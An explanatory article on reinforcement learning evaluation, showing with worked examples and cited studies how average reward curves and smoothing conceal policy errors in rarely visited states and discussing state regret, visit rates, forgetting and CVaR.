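# How average reward curves hide errors in rarely visited states, and what exact optimal policies reveal

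## Policies, states and what a reward curve plots

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Its decisions earn numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers usually judge the result by a reward curve, which plots the agent's average score against the amount of training. Even if the curve climbs and then flattens near the best attainable score, the agent may choose wrongly in most of the situations it could face. Song (2026), in *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle*, trained a blackjack agent whose final average came within 0.05 bets per hand of the optimum, but which picked the optimal play in only 46% of the game's decision situations. The two results are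 compatible because the average weights each situation by how often it comes up, while the 46% counts every situation once.

### States, actions and returns

This section uses a commuter's morning trip to define its terms. The commuter can cycle from home to the office in 40 minutes, or walk 10 minutes to the railway station. On 98 mornings in 100, the trains are running and the ride to the office takes 20 minutes. On the other two, the line is down, and waiting for service to resume and then riding takes 60 minutes on average. A bus from the station to the office takes 35 minutes on any morning.

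A *state* is a situation in which the agent must choose. The three states in this task are being at home, being at the station with trains running, and being at the station with the line down. When a task has few enough states to list in a table, each state is called a *cell*. An *action* is one of the options open in a state. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. An *episode* is one complete pass through the task, here a single trip. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action, here minus the minutes the action took, and the *return* is the total reward of one episode. Cycling gives a return of −40. Since the line fails at random, the same policy produces different returns on different mornings, so the natural score for a policy π is its expected return, J(π).

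Many training algorithms instead maximise a discounted return, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is the plain total, as for the commuter. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that published scores on Atari games, a standard test bed, leave the discount out, so the plotted quantity is not the one most of the agents were optimising. The discount factor also affects what counts as a mistake, because a policy that is optimal under one discount factor may not be optimal under another.

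### Optimal values, regret and visit rates

To call an action wrong, one needs a standard of comparison. The optimal value of a state, V∗(s), is the largest expected return that any policy can obtain from state s onward. The optimal action value, Q∗(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Each quantity defines the other:

Q∗(s, a) = E[r + V∗(s′)]

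V∗(s) = the largest Q∗(s, a) over the actions a available in s

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E denotes expectation. The value is zero once the episode has ended. In every state, an optimal policy π∗ takes an action with the largest Q∗.

Calculating V∗ for the commuter starts at the office and works backwards. If the line is down, taking the bus is worth −35 and waiting is worth −60, so V∗ is −35. If trains are running, V∗ is −20. At home, walking to the station is worth −10 + 0.98 × (−20) + 0.02 × (−35) = −30.3 and cycling is worth −40, so walking is optimal and V∗ is −30.3.

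*State regret* is the difference V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a), which is the expected return the agent loses by taking action a in state s instead of the best action. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. Waiting when the line is down has a regret of 25 minutes, and cycling from home has a regret of 9.7 minutes. The definition assumes the agent acts optimally afterwards, so it measures the loss from one choice at a time, and a second mistake later in the episode counts towards the regret in the state where it happens.

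The *return gap*, J(π∗) − J(π), compares whole policies by subtracting the agent's expected return from the optimal policy's. A commuter who walks to the station, boards the train when there is one, and always waits when there is none has an expected return of −30.8. The return gap is therefore half a minute, although the policy is wrong in one of the three states and the commuter loses 25 minutes each time they reach it.

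The *visit rate* of a state is the expected number of times per episode that a given policy visits it. The station with the line down has a visit rate of 0.02 under any policy that walks to the station, and multiplying the 25 minutes by that rate gives the half minute. Under the policy of always cycling, the same state has a visit rate of zero, so the rate depends on the policy and the task as well as the state. A state is *reachable* if some legal sequence of play can produce it, even if the agent's own policy never does. It is *rare* if it can occur but has a very low visit rate under the policy being trained or tested.

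The agent also learns from the states it visits. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) note in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that an agent trained for return from the usual starting point gets few opportunities to improve its policy in seldom-visited states. For example, a commuter who always cycles gets no evidence about whether to wait for a broken-down train.

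### From single returns to a curve

A reward curve is drawn from a list of returns, one for each episode the agent plays. In the simplest procedure, the researcher logs these returns during training, while the agent is still exploring. An exploring agent takes some actions that currently look inferior, because it cannot otherwise discover that one of them is better. In an example from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the agent takes its highest-rated action 80% of the time for the first 100,000 steps, and always for the next 100,000. The textbook plots the running total of reward, so the slope at the end of the curve shows how good the settled policy is. Research papers more often plot the average return per episode, usually against the number of interactions with the environment.

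Returns vary from episode to episode, and a plot of them can be hard to read. Researchers usually plot a moving average instead, in which each point is the mean of the last w returns. They then repeat the training several times with different random seeds, the numbers that initialise the computer's random choices, and average the resulting curves. With a window of 100 episodes and five runs, each point is the mean of 500 returns. Those returns come from several policies, because each run has its own policy, which may have changed many times between the first and last episodes in the window.

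In *Open RL Benchmark*, Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024) reviewed the learning curves in a selection of key publications and found no uniform practice for any element of the plot. Several papers smoothed their curves without describing the method, some probably smoothed them without saying so, and only one described its smoothing precisely. Depending on the paper, the shaded band around a curve showed one standard deviation, half a standard deviation, the full range between the best and worst runs, or a 95% confidence interval. Some papers did not say what the band showed.

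Averaging over runs is necessary because the random seed can affect results more than the choice between two training methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts an experiment by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed gave learning curves that did not overlap. But the average may not be close to the score of any single run. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to evolve training algorithms, reports an example from MountainCar, a small test problem in which an underpowered car must get up a hill. Each run either succeeds with a score of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. One evolved algorithm averaged −178.6 over three runs, two of which failed, and −144.9 over ten runs, eight of which succeeded. A popular alternative to the mean, the interquartile mean, discards the best and worst quarters of the runs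 before averaging, so with two failures in ten it would drop both of them.

More runs make the average more precise. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, repeated its training 20 times on each of eight tasks. With three runs, the confidence bands of the competing methods overlapped for most of training, so the plot did not settle which method was better. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the mean final score with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. A narrow band means that further runs would probably give a similar mean return. It does not show which states the agent handles badly, because even a hundred runs that all make the same mistake in the same rare state will have similar returns.

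### Separate evaluation

The alternative to logging training returns is to pause training at intervals and run the frozen policy on fresh episodes with exploration turned off. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark built on cellular automata, does this every 10,000 steps of a 200,000-step run, averaging over 20 episodes for each rule of the environment, and repeats the run with 20 seeds.

Accounts differ on which procedure is more common. Huang and colleagues say separate evaluation was more common in the papers they examined. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers often build curves from training data to avoid running separate evaluations. Readers therefore need to check which procedure each paper used, because training returns can be too low or too high. They can be too low because exploratory actions reduce the policy's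 return, and because a moving window includes returns from earlier, usually weaker, versions of the policy. However, Echevarrieta and colleagues cite evidence that estimates from training data are optimistic compared with separate validation, and suggest as one reason that the same episodes are used both to update the policy and to score it.

Their own experiment gives an idea of the practical difference. They trained agents on seven simulated control tasks with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, using 30 seeds per task. They then compared three rules for choosing which policy from a run to report: the last policy, the one with the best average over recent training episodes, and the one that performed best in separate validation episodes. Validation required additional interaction equal to about a fifth of that used for training. To compare the chosen policies, they ran every policy from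 the same 500 starting states. Validation picked the better policy in roughly 66% of its comparisons with each of the other two rules, and another 8% were ties.

Even a separate evaluation overstates the agent's performance if the researcher reports the best of many scores, since the highest score is usually partly due to luck. When *RLDISCOVER* re-tested nine winning algorithms it had selected this way, seven scored slightly lower than they had at selection.

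There is still a case for using training returns. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed, as a standard for Atari games, reporting the average return of the last k training episodes, with no evaluation phase. It argued that an agent that must learn while it works should perform well while it learns, and that a method whose performance keeps collapsing should score poorly. For an agent that finishes learning before anyone relies on it, the quality of the final policy matters more, and separate evaluation measures that more directly. But separate evaluation also averages returns over episodes that the policy itself generates. Switching off exploration removes the exploratory errors, but a state's effect on the average still depends on how often the frozen policy visits it. The frozen policy may visit some states even less often than the agent did in training, because random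 exploration occasionally takes an agent to places its settled policy avoids.

### Why the curve is the default report

Expected return is the quantity the agent is meant to maximise, so estimating it is the most direct way to evaluate a training method. The estimate requires only running the agent and adding up rewards, and a single number per policy makes methods easy to rank. State regret requires V∗ and Q∗, which are unknown for most tasks of interest. Echevarrieta and colleagues note that even a policy's own expected return can be computed exactly only when the rules of the environment are known and the sets of states and actions are small enough.

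Jordan and colleagues measured how often reinforcement learning papers make such comparisons. They found 188 papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, with reinforcement learning in the title or keywords, and excluded those whose main contribution was theoretical. Of the 144 papers left, 131 (91%) compared the performance of at least two methods on one or more tasks, but only 51 (35%) contained an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works. The count is four years old and covers all performance comparisons, not specifically reward curves.

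More recent writing suggests that the habit persists. In 2025, Castro described accumulated reward as the typical measure of progress, and urged researchers to put less weight on aggregate scores and analyse results game by game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "reward-only reporting" as a common evaluation failure, whose symptom is high reward but poor real-world metrics. It recommends also reporting task success, safety and efficiency. Both remedies add detail about a whole game or task, but a policy can still be wrong in many states within it.

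Jordan and colleagues studied a small maze of four rooms, where they could compute the optimal value of every state for an agent that keeps exploring at a fixed rate. Alongside the usual plot of return, they plotted the distance between the agent's state values and the optimal ones, counting every state equally. Methods that restarted the agent in rarely visited states improved the policy over more of the maze, but none of the methods they tested came close to the optimal values across all states.

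## How averaging and smoothing hide errors in rare states

An average return can hide an error in a rarely visited state for two reasons. First, each state counts towards the average in proportion to how often the agent visits it, so a rare state has little weight however many episodes the researcher runs. Second, returns vary from episode to episode, often by far more than the error lowers the average, so it takes many episodes to detect a small loss. Some methods for making noisy results readable also discard the few episodes in which the error appeared.

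### The return gap as a sum over states

The return gap has an exact breakdown by state:

J(π∗) − J(π) = Σ n(s) × [V∗(s) − Q∗(s, π(s))]

The sum runs over all states, n(s) is the visit rate of state s under the agent's policy, and the bracketed term is the state regret of the action the agent takes there. If the policy chooses randomly among several actions, the bracketed term is their average regret, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

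This is a version of the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the lemma for any two policies and discounted returns in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) counts their paper among the first to state it. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) give the form above, for episodes of fixed length, in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*. They note that it holds even when several actions tie for best, since it uses only the optimal values and the agent's own visits.

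The proof follows the agent through one episode. Since Q∗(s, a) is the expected value of r + V∗(s′), the regret at each step is the expected value of V∗(s) − r − V∗(s′). For an episode with three decisions, these terms add up to

[V∗(s₀) − r₀ − V∗(s₁)] + [V∗(s₁) − r₁ − V∗(s₂)] + [V∗(s₂) − r₂ − 0]

The final zero is the value after the episode has ended. V∗(s₁) and V∗(s₂) each appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel (the sum telescopes). This leaves V∗(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + r₂), the optimal value of the starting state minus the return the agent obtained. Its average over episodes is J(π∗) − J(π), which is also the agent's expected total regret per episode. Grouping that total by state gives the sum of each state's regret times its visit rate. With a discount factor, a visit at step k counts as γᵏ of a visit, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

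For the commuter who always waits for a broken-down train, the only non-zero term in the sum is the one for the station with the line down, and it equals the half-minute gap in return.

The formula assigns each loss to the state where the agent departs from optimal play, but the cause may lie in another state. Suppose the line fails on 40 mornings in 100 instead of two. Walking to the station and taking the bus when necessary has an expected return of −10 + 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−35) = −36, which is better than −40 for cycling. A commuter who would wait for the train instead can expect only −10 + 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−60) = −46 from walking, and so cycles. The formula assigns the whole four-minute return gap to the decision at home and none of it to the station, which the commuter never visits. Yet changing only the decision at home would make the trip six minutes longer on average, because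 the commuter would still wait for the train when the line fails.

A mirrored version of the lemma reveals the error at the station. It counts the optimal policy's visits instead of the agent's, and it values each action by what the agent would obtain afterwards under its own policy. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) proves it for finite episodes with the same kind of telescoping sum. In the example, the decision at home contributes −6 and the decision at the station contributes 0.4 × 25 = 10, so the total is again 4.

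Kakade and Langford warned that a learning agent can find nothing worth changing along its usual path and still be far from the optimum, like the cycling commuter. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. A small change to the policy alters the return in proportion to the advantages in the states the agent currently visits, but the distance to the optimum depends on the advantages in the states the optimal policy visits.

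The agent's return gap limits the regret in each state. Regret is never negative, so no state can contribute more than the whole gap, and a state's regret is at most the gap divided by its visit rate. With a gap of 0.05, regret is at most 0.1 in a state the agent visits every second episode, but could be as high as 50 in a state it visits once in 1,000 episodes. If no decision can lower the return by more than 2, a gap of 0.05 tightens that limit only in states the agent visits more than once in 40 episodes.

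### Two worked examples

Two agents might each play perfectly except for one kind of mistake. The first reaches a certain state once in 1,000 episodes and takes an action there with a regret of 50. In 5% of episodes, the second makes a mistake that lowers its return by 1. Their expected returns fall short of optimal by 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Because these gaps are equal, averaging over more episodes will not separate the agents.

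A task might have one common state, which the agent meets in every episode and plays correctly, and 1,000 rare states, each of which it meets once in a million episodes and plays wrongly, with a regret of 1. The return gap is then 1,000 × 0.000001 × 1 = 0.001. On a plot 10 centimetres high whose vertical axis spans 2 units of return, correcting all 1,000 mistakes would raise the curve by a twentieth of a millimetre.

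The action-match rate, the share of states in which the agent takes an optimal action, is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Yet about 99.9% of the agent's decisions during play are correct, because in 1,000 episodes it makes 1,000 decisions in the common state and, on average, one in a rare state. Whether the remaining 0.1% matters depends on what the agent is for, but neither the return nor the share of correct decisions during play shows that the agent is wrong in 1,000 of the 1,001 states.

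### Slow correction in the same states

Visit rates also govern how fast an agent corrects its mistakes. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected return. The simplest policy of this kind is the tabular softmax policy, which keeps a separate number θ(s, a) for every action in every state and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its number. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, restate a known formula for its gradient. Without discounting, it reads

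∂J/∂θ(s, a) = n(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action and A(s, a) is its advantage. The visit rate n(s) is the same factor that shrinks an error's share of the return gap.

Suppose a state has two actions, one better by 1, and a policy chooses each half the time. The better action then has an advantage of 0.5. Its gradient is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the agent visits the state once per episode, but only 0.00000025 if the agent visits it once in a million episodes. With the same small step size, the rare state needs about a million times as many updates to reach the same probability of the right action.

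That calculation assumes exact gradients. In practice, the agent estimates the gradient from a batch of episodes, and most batches contain no visits to a very rare state, so the estimate is usually zero. Kakade and Langford point out that zero is close to the true gradient in size but doesn't indicate its direction, which the agent needs.

The factor π(a|s) slows learning further when the policy has already settled on a wrong action. Mei and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, which earn rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the policy gives the best action a tiny probability of 2ε, it loses almost 1 per decision on average, yet the gradient's length is at most 3ε. This factor is multiplied by the state's visit rate. In a state with a visit rate of 0.001, where the policy takes the right action 1% of the time and the wrong one earns 1 less, the gradient for the right action is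 about 0.00001.

Improving the policy in one state can also reduce visits to another. Kakade and Langford's example has two states, i and j. At the start, the agent spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. Gradient updates make it more likely to stay in i, so it visits j less and has less opportunity to learn there. The share of time in j drops as low as one in ten million, and the average reward becomes almost flat at 1. The policy is still well short of the best one, but someone looking only at the curve would probably conclude that training had converged.

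Kakade and Langford attributed the problem to the objective, which they called "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". They proposed starting episodes from a more even spread of states and maximising the average return from those starts. A policy that is optimal from every state maximises both objectives. But if the agent's policy class doesn't contain such a policy, the best available policy for the even spread may do badly from the real starting point. The method also requires placing the agent in chosen states, which is usually easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

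Starting equally often from every state does not guarantee fast learning either. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a task with at most three actions per state. They gave the tabular softmax method exact gradients, a uniform distribution of starting states and an initial policy that chose every action equally often. The number of updates it needs to reduce the average value error over all states to 0.07 still grows at least exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead rewards matter. The key states form a chain, and the learning time for each is at least roughly the learning time for the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. They designed this worst case for a proof, so it is weak evidence about typical tasks.

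Li and colleagues contrast this result with natural policy gradient methods, which have much better guarantees. In the tabular softmax case, the natural gradient divides out the visit rate, so with exact advantages the agent learns as fast in a rare state as in a common one with the same advantages. An agent that must estimate those advantages from its own experience still needs to visit the rare state.

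### Sharing parameters between states

When an agent uses a table, updating one state's entries doesn't change the policy in any other state. Most large tasks have too many states for a table, so the agent uses a neural network whose parameters affect its behaviour in all states. This can help in rare states. For example, a network that has learned to brake for obstacles in common situations may also brake for one it never met in training. But an update that improves behaviour in common states may also make the action in a rare state worse, and the agent may have no experience of that state to correct the error.

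*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses *churn* to mean unintended changes in a network's outputs for states outside the batch used in an update. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often an update changes the action the agent rates highest. They tested two agents that play Atari games and learn action values with neural networks. A single update on 32 transitions changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, and a single update changed it in about 6% for R2D2. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

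Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. A reward curve can therefore be flat while the policy keeps changing in many states. Schaul and colleagues also found that these changes can help the agent explore, because a changing policy tries different actions. In many games, the agent still performed well after they removed deliberate random exploration. They estimated these percentages from the agent's stored experience, so the figures cover only states the agent visited. The experiment did not measure other states, though they are probably no more stable.

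An average can even rise while performance in one state falls. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out the learning dynamics of a task with two equally common situations, each with one correct action out of two. The policy had separate parameters for each situation plus one shared parameter. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of the correct action in the two situations. In the limit of small steps, J₂ changes at the rate

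2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and the formula for J₁ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. At J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, the first probability rises at a rate of 0.1025 and the second falls at a rate of 0.0063. The total return goes up, so the reward curve looks healthy while the agent gets worse in the second situation.

The agent usually returns to the neglected situation once it has mastered the other, but by then it learns very slowly there, so the curve shows a long plateau. With eight situations, most runs passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last. This interference largely disappeared when each situation had its own parameters, and it also disappeared when the training data came from uniformly random actions instead of the agent's own policy. The situations were equally frequent, so the plateaus do not depend on rarity, but a low visit rate would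 slow learning in the neglected situation further.

### Forgetting a dangerous state

An agent may also learn the right action in a dangerous state and later lose it because its policy has improved. At first it meets the danger often, and the network learns to give low values to the actions that lead there. The agent then avoids the danger and collects little new experience of it. Many agents train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience, and the old disasters eventually drop out of it. Updates continue to change the network's shared parameters, but the buffer no longer contains data to correct the values near the danger. When those values have drifted far enough, the agent starts taking actions that lead to the danger again.

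Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) built a simple game to demonstrate this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and each turn takes a small, slightly random step left or right. The reward is the player's height, but going over the right-hand edge ends the episode. The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates action values with a neural network, quickly learned a good policy and avoided the edge, but with further training it came to move right from every position. On CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

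A tabular agent does not forget in this way, because its entries for the dangerous states change only when it visits them again. Lipton and colleagues gave the DQN a second network that predicts whether disaster is near. This network trains on a permanent store of the states that preceded past disasters, and its predictions lower the values the DQN learns. On the hill, every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 attempts, while replaying the disasters more often did not improve on the plain DQN. In the Atari game Seaquest, the addition raised the score substantially but left the rate of lost lives about the same, so a better average return did not mean fewer of the failures the method was designed to prevent.

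More recent evidence supports the role of the replay buffer. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which has no long-term store of experience, lost its skill at perpendicular parking soon after the next task began. SAC, which trains from a replay buffer, still had data from perpendicular parking up to step 1 million, and its performance began to fall around step 1.25 million. Old data was also lost in Lipton and colleagues' game, though there the data changed because the agent improved, not because researchers switched the task.

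*RL's Razor* (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. It used three language-model tasks and one simulated robot task. For the same gain on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost less of their earlier ability. The amount of forgetting closely followed how far training had moved the model's output probabilities. Earlier abilities were measured with benchmark scores, which are also averages and could miss a loss confined to a few unusual inputs.

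Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that an agent's behaviour can change without any change in its score, so they measure forgetting from the learner's predictions. They train the learner on data it has generated itself, which contain nothing new, and measure how much its predictions change. Every deep learning setting they tried showed some forgetting, including a DQN on CartPole. They do not treat all forgetting as harmful, because in their regression experiments the fastest learning came with a moderate amount of it.

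### Smoothing and the number of episodes

Noise in the returns hides errors even in states that have a noticeable weight in the average. If the policy is fixed and the returns are independent with standard deviation σ, the mean of the last w returns typically differs from the true expected return by about σ/√w, its standard error. With σ = 1 and a window of 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.1.

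Many plots use an exponential average instead of a window. Each new point is β times the previous point plus (1 − β) times the latest return. Once the average has settled, its variance v satisfies

v = β²v + (1 − β)²σ²

and solving for v gives a standard error of σ√((1 − β)/(1 + β)). With β = 0.99 this is 0.071σ, the same as for a window of 199 episodes. Both averages also lag behind the agent by the same amount, since the returns in them are on average 99 episodes old.

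In either case the weights on the returns add up to 1, so for a fixed policy the expected height of the smoothed curve is still J(π). Smoothing doesn't change the weighting of states, but it does change how a rare, serious mistake looks on the plot. For the agent that loses 50 once in 1,000 episodes, about nine in ten windows of 100 episodes contain no visit to the bad state. When a visit occurs, the curve drops by 0.5, stays down for 100 episodes and recovers. A reader could easily mistake the dip for a passing instability in training. If the plot averages five runs, a visit in one of them lowers the curve by only 0.1.

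To see a return gap g at two standard errors, one needs (2σ/g)² episodes. With σ = 1, a gap of 0.05, roughly what remained at the end of Song's smoothed blackjack curve, takes 1,600 episodes. A gap of 0.001, as in the example with 1,000 rare states, takes 4 million. These figures are optimistic in two respects:

- They assume that the optimal return is known exactly. If the researcher has to estimate it by running a second policy, each policy needs twice as many episodes. Running both from the same starting states, as Echevarrieta and colleagues did, can recover some of that cost.
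- A true gap of two standard errors produces an estimate above that threshold only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about twice as many episodes.

Rare, large errors are harder to detect than frequent, small ones with the same average loss, because they make the returns more variable. Suppose returns would have a standard deviation of 1 without the mistake. If the mistake loses an extra 1 point in 5% of episodes, the variance rises to about 1.05, and the average loss of 0.05 takes about 1,700 episodes to reach two standard errors. If it loses an extra 50 points in one episode per 1,000, the variance rises to about 3.5, and the same average loss takes about 5,600 episodes. The standard error may also mislead in a short test. A test of 1,600 episodes has about a 20% chance (0.999¹⁶⁰⁰) of never reaching the bad state, and then neither the mean nor the measured spread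 reflects the error.

When failures are easy to recognise, such as a crash or a fall, a researcher can count them instead of averaging returns. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at the 95% level. For large n this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 episodes without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million such episodes. The Tape benchmark runs only 20 episodes for each rule at each evaluation, so even if none of them fails, the exact limit is about 14%.

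The rule applies only to a frozen policy, since during training each episode tests a slightly different one. It also requires that someone can recognize a failure when it happens. Many wrong actions only lower the odds of a good result, so the episode may still end well and the error go unrecorded, as when a card player makes a bad decision but wins the hand.

### Pooling results across runs

Much of the work on better statistics in reinforcement learning concerns variation between training runs. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting the interquartile mean instead of the median, then a common summary. Jordan and colleagues accept that robust measures, which extreme runs affect less, need fewer runs to establish a difference. They still used the ordinary mean in their own study, arguing that anyone who wants an algorithm to work reliably should use a measure that includes the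 worst results.

The choice between the mean, median and interquartile mean can determine whether a rare error affects the reported score. Suppose a researcher trains 20 agents that all lose 50 in the same rare state, and tests each for 100 episodes with σ = 1. Each agent has about a 9.5% chance of meeting the state during its test, so on average about two of the 20 scores drop by 0.5 or more. The interquartile mean discards the five lowest and five highest scores. More than 99% of the time, at most five agents meet the state, and almost all of their scores are then among the five lowest. The median depends only on the middle of the ranking, so the size of those losses does not affect it either. The mean includes them, and its expected value reflects the full loss of 0.05, but with 2,000 episodes in total it is too noisy to establish a gap that small.

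The opposite case is a mistake that only some agents make. If three of the 20 agents fail badly and consistently, the mean falls but the median and interquartile mean barely move. Both robust measures then describe a typical run fairly but understate the risk of a bad one.

Jordan and colleagues also tested whether the usual confidence intervals are reliable. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each algorithm and task, and treated the results as the true performance. They then drew small samples from these results, as if each sample were a separate study, and computed 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. When every task had equal weight, the intervals contained the true value 95% of the time only with more than 100 seeds per algorithm and task, whereas highly cited papers often use one, three or five.

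The ranking of algorithms may also depend on where along the curve a researcher compares them. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained a range of Atari agents with 100,000 interactions and with 200 million frames, and the rankings differed. The dueling network, a design from 2016, did better with little data than several methods that had beaten it with plentiful data. Researchers working on the low-data benchmark had often left it out of their comparisons because they assumed that the algorithms that did best with plentiful data would also do best with little.

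All these improvements help a researcher estimate or compare average returns more accurately. But each run's expected return already combines its states according to their visit rates, and a summary over runs cannot separate them again. In the example with 1,000 rare states, unlimited runs would show that the policy's return gap is exactly 0.001. Another policy could have the same gap if it played every rare state correctly and made a mistake with a regret of 0.001 in the common state. The first policy is right in one of the 1,001 states and the second is right in 1,000, but a researcher can tell them apart only by checking individual states.

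## When errors in rare states matter

If the reward measures everything that matters, expected return already gives each mistake the right weight, which is its visit rate times its regret. A wrong action in a state that never occurs does not lower the return. In that case, the policy that is wrong in 1,000 of its 1,001 states and loses 0.001 per episode is a very good policy.

The case against relying on its average has three premises:

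1. The agent takes wrong actions in many rarely visited states.
2. Its average return is still close to optimal, so the average does not reveal those actions.
3. Some of those actions would do serious harm once people rely on the agent.

If all three premises are true, a near-optimal average is not enough evidence that the agent is fit for use. The first is a factual claim about a particular agent, which a researcher can establish only by checking states separately. Song found many wrong choices in the blackjack agent alongside a near-optimal average, so most of those choices must occur in rare states or be small mistakes. The second premise follows from the sum over states whenever the visit rates are low enough. The objection is only to the third, on the grounds that harm serious at its actual frequency would visibly lower the expected return.

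That denial depends on four assumptions. The reward must count the harm in full. The reported figure must be close to the true expected return, which it may not be if the harm hasn't yet occurred in the sample. The agent must visit states at the same rates in use as in testing, and nobody can be steering it towards its mistakes. If all four hold, the objection succeeds, at least for someone who cares only about averages.

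### Equal averages, different worst cases

Some people care about more than the average. Of the two agents compared earlier, one loses 50 points in one episode per 1,000 and the other loses 1 point in 5% of episodes, so their average loss is the same. If both score 0 the rest of the time, the first agent's worst episode is 50 times as bad as the second's.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure widely used in finance, separates them. For a chosen fraction α, it is the average return over the worst α of episodes:

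| Worst share of episodes (α) | Loses 50 once in 1,000 | Loses 1 in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −50 | −1 |
| 1% | −5 | −1 |
| 5% | −1 | −1 |
| 100% | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the return G varies continuously, CVaR is the expected value of G given that G falls below its α-quantile, the value that a fraction α of returns do not exceed. A more general definition also covers cases like the 1% row, where one outcome straddles the cut-off:

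CVaR_α(G) = the largest value, over all numbers c, of c − E[max(c − G, 0)] / α

For the first agent at α = 1%, the best choice is c = 0, which gives 0 − (0.001 × 50) / 0.01 = −5. The choice of α matters a good deal, since the two agents are equal again at 5%.

A defender of expected return can answer that if one loss of 50 is worse than 50 losses of 1, the reward should penalize the rare loss more heavily. If the rare loss were 500, the first agent would lose an average of 0.5 per episode, and the two agents' average returns would differ. Part of the case for CVaR is therefore a case for correcting the reward. But the two approaches are not equivalent, because which episodes count as the worst 1% depends on the whole distribution of returns, so no fixed rescaling of each return will reproduce CVaR in general.

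The number of episodes matters too. Over a million episodes, both agents lose about 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,600 for the first and 220 for the second. An operator who covers all the losses will hardly notice the difference. But if a single loss of 50 would bankrupt the operator, the first agent has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without bankrupting the operator, and later gains can't make up for the failure.

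A CVaR estimate can't reflect a harm that never occurred during testing. A test of 1,000 episodes has the same 37% chance of never reaching the first agent's bad state. The estimated CVaR is then 0 at every α, so the more dangerous agent looks flawless.

### Harm that the reward caps or omits

Suppose a designer caps the loss from any episode at 1, perhaps to keep training stable. The first agent's average loss drops from 0.05 to 0.001, so it now appears 50 times better than the second, though its real losses haven't changed. If the reward omits a harm altogether, causing that harm adds no regret, and the average won't reflect it however many episodes are run.

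A crash rate, like an average training reward, weights each situation by how often it comes up. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, puts its rate of injury-causing crashes per mile 82% below that of comparable human drivers. Yet on November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

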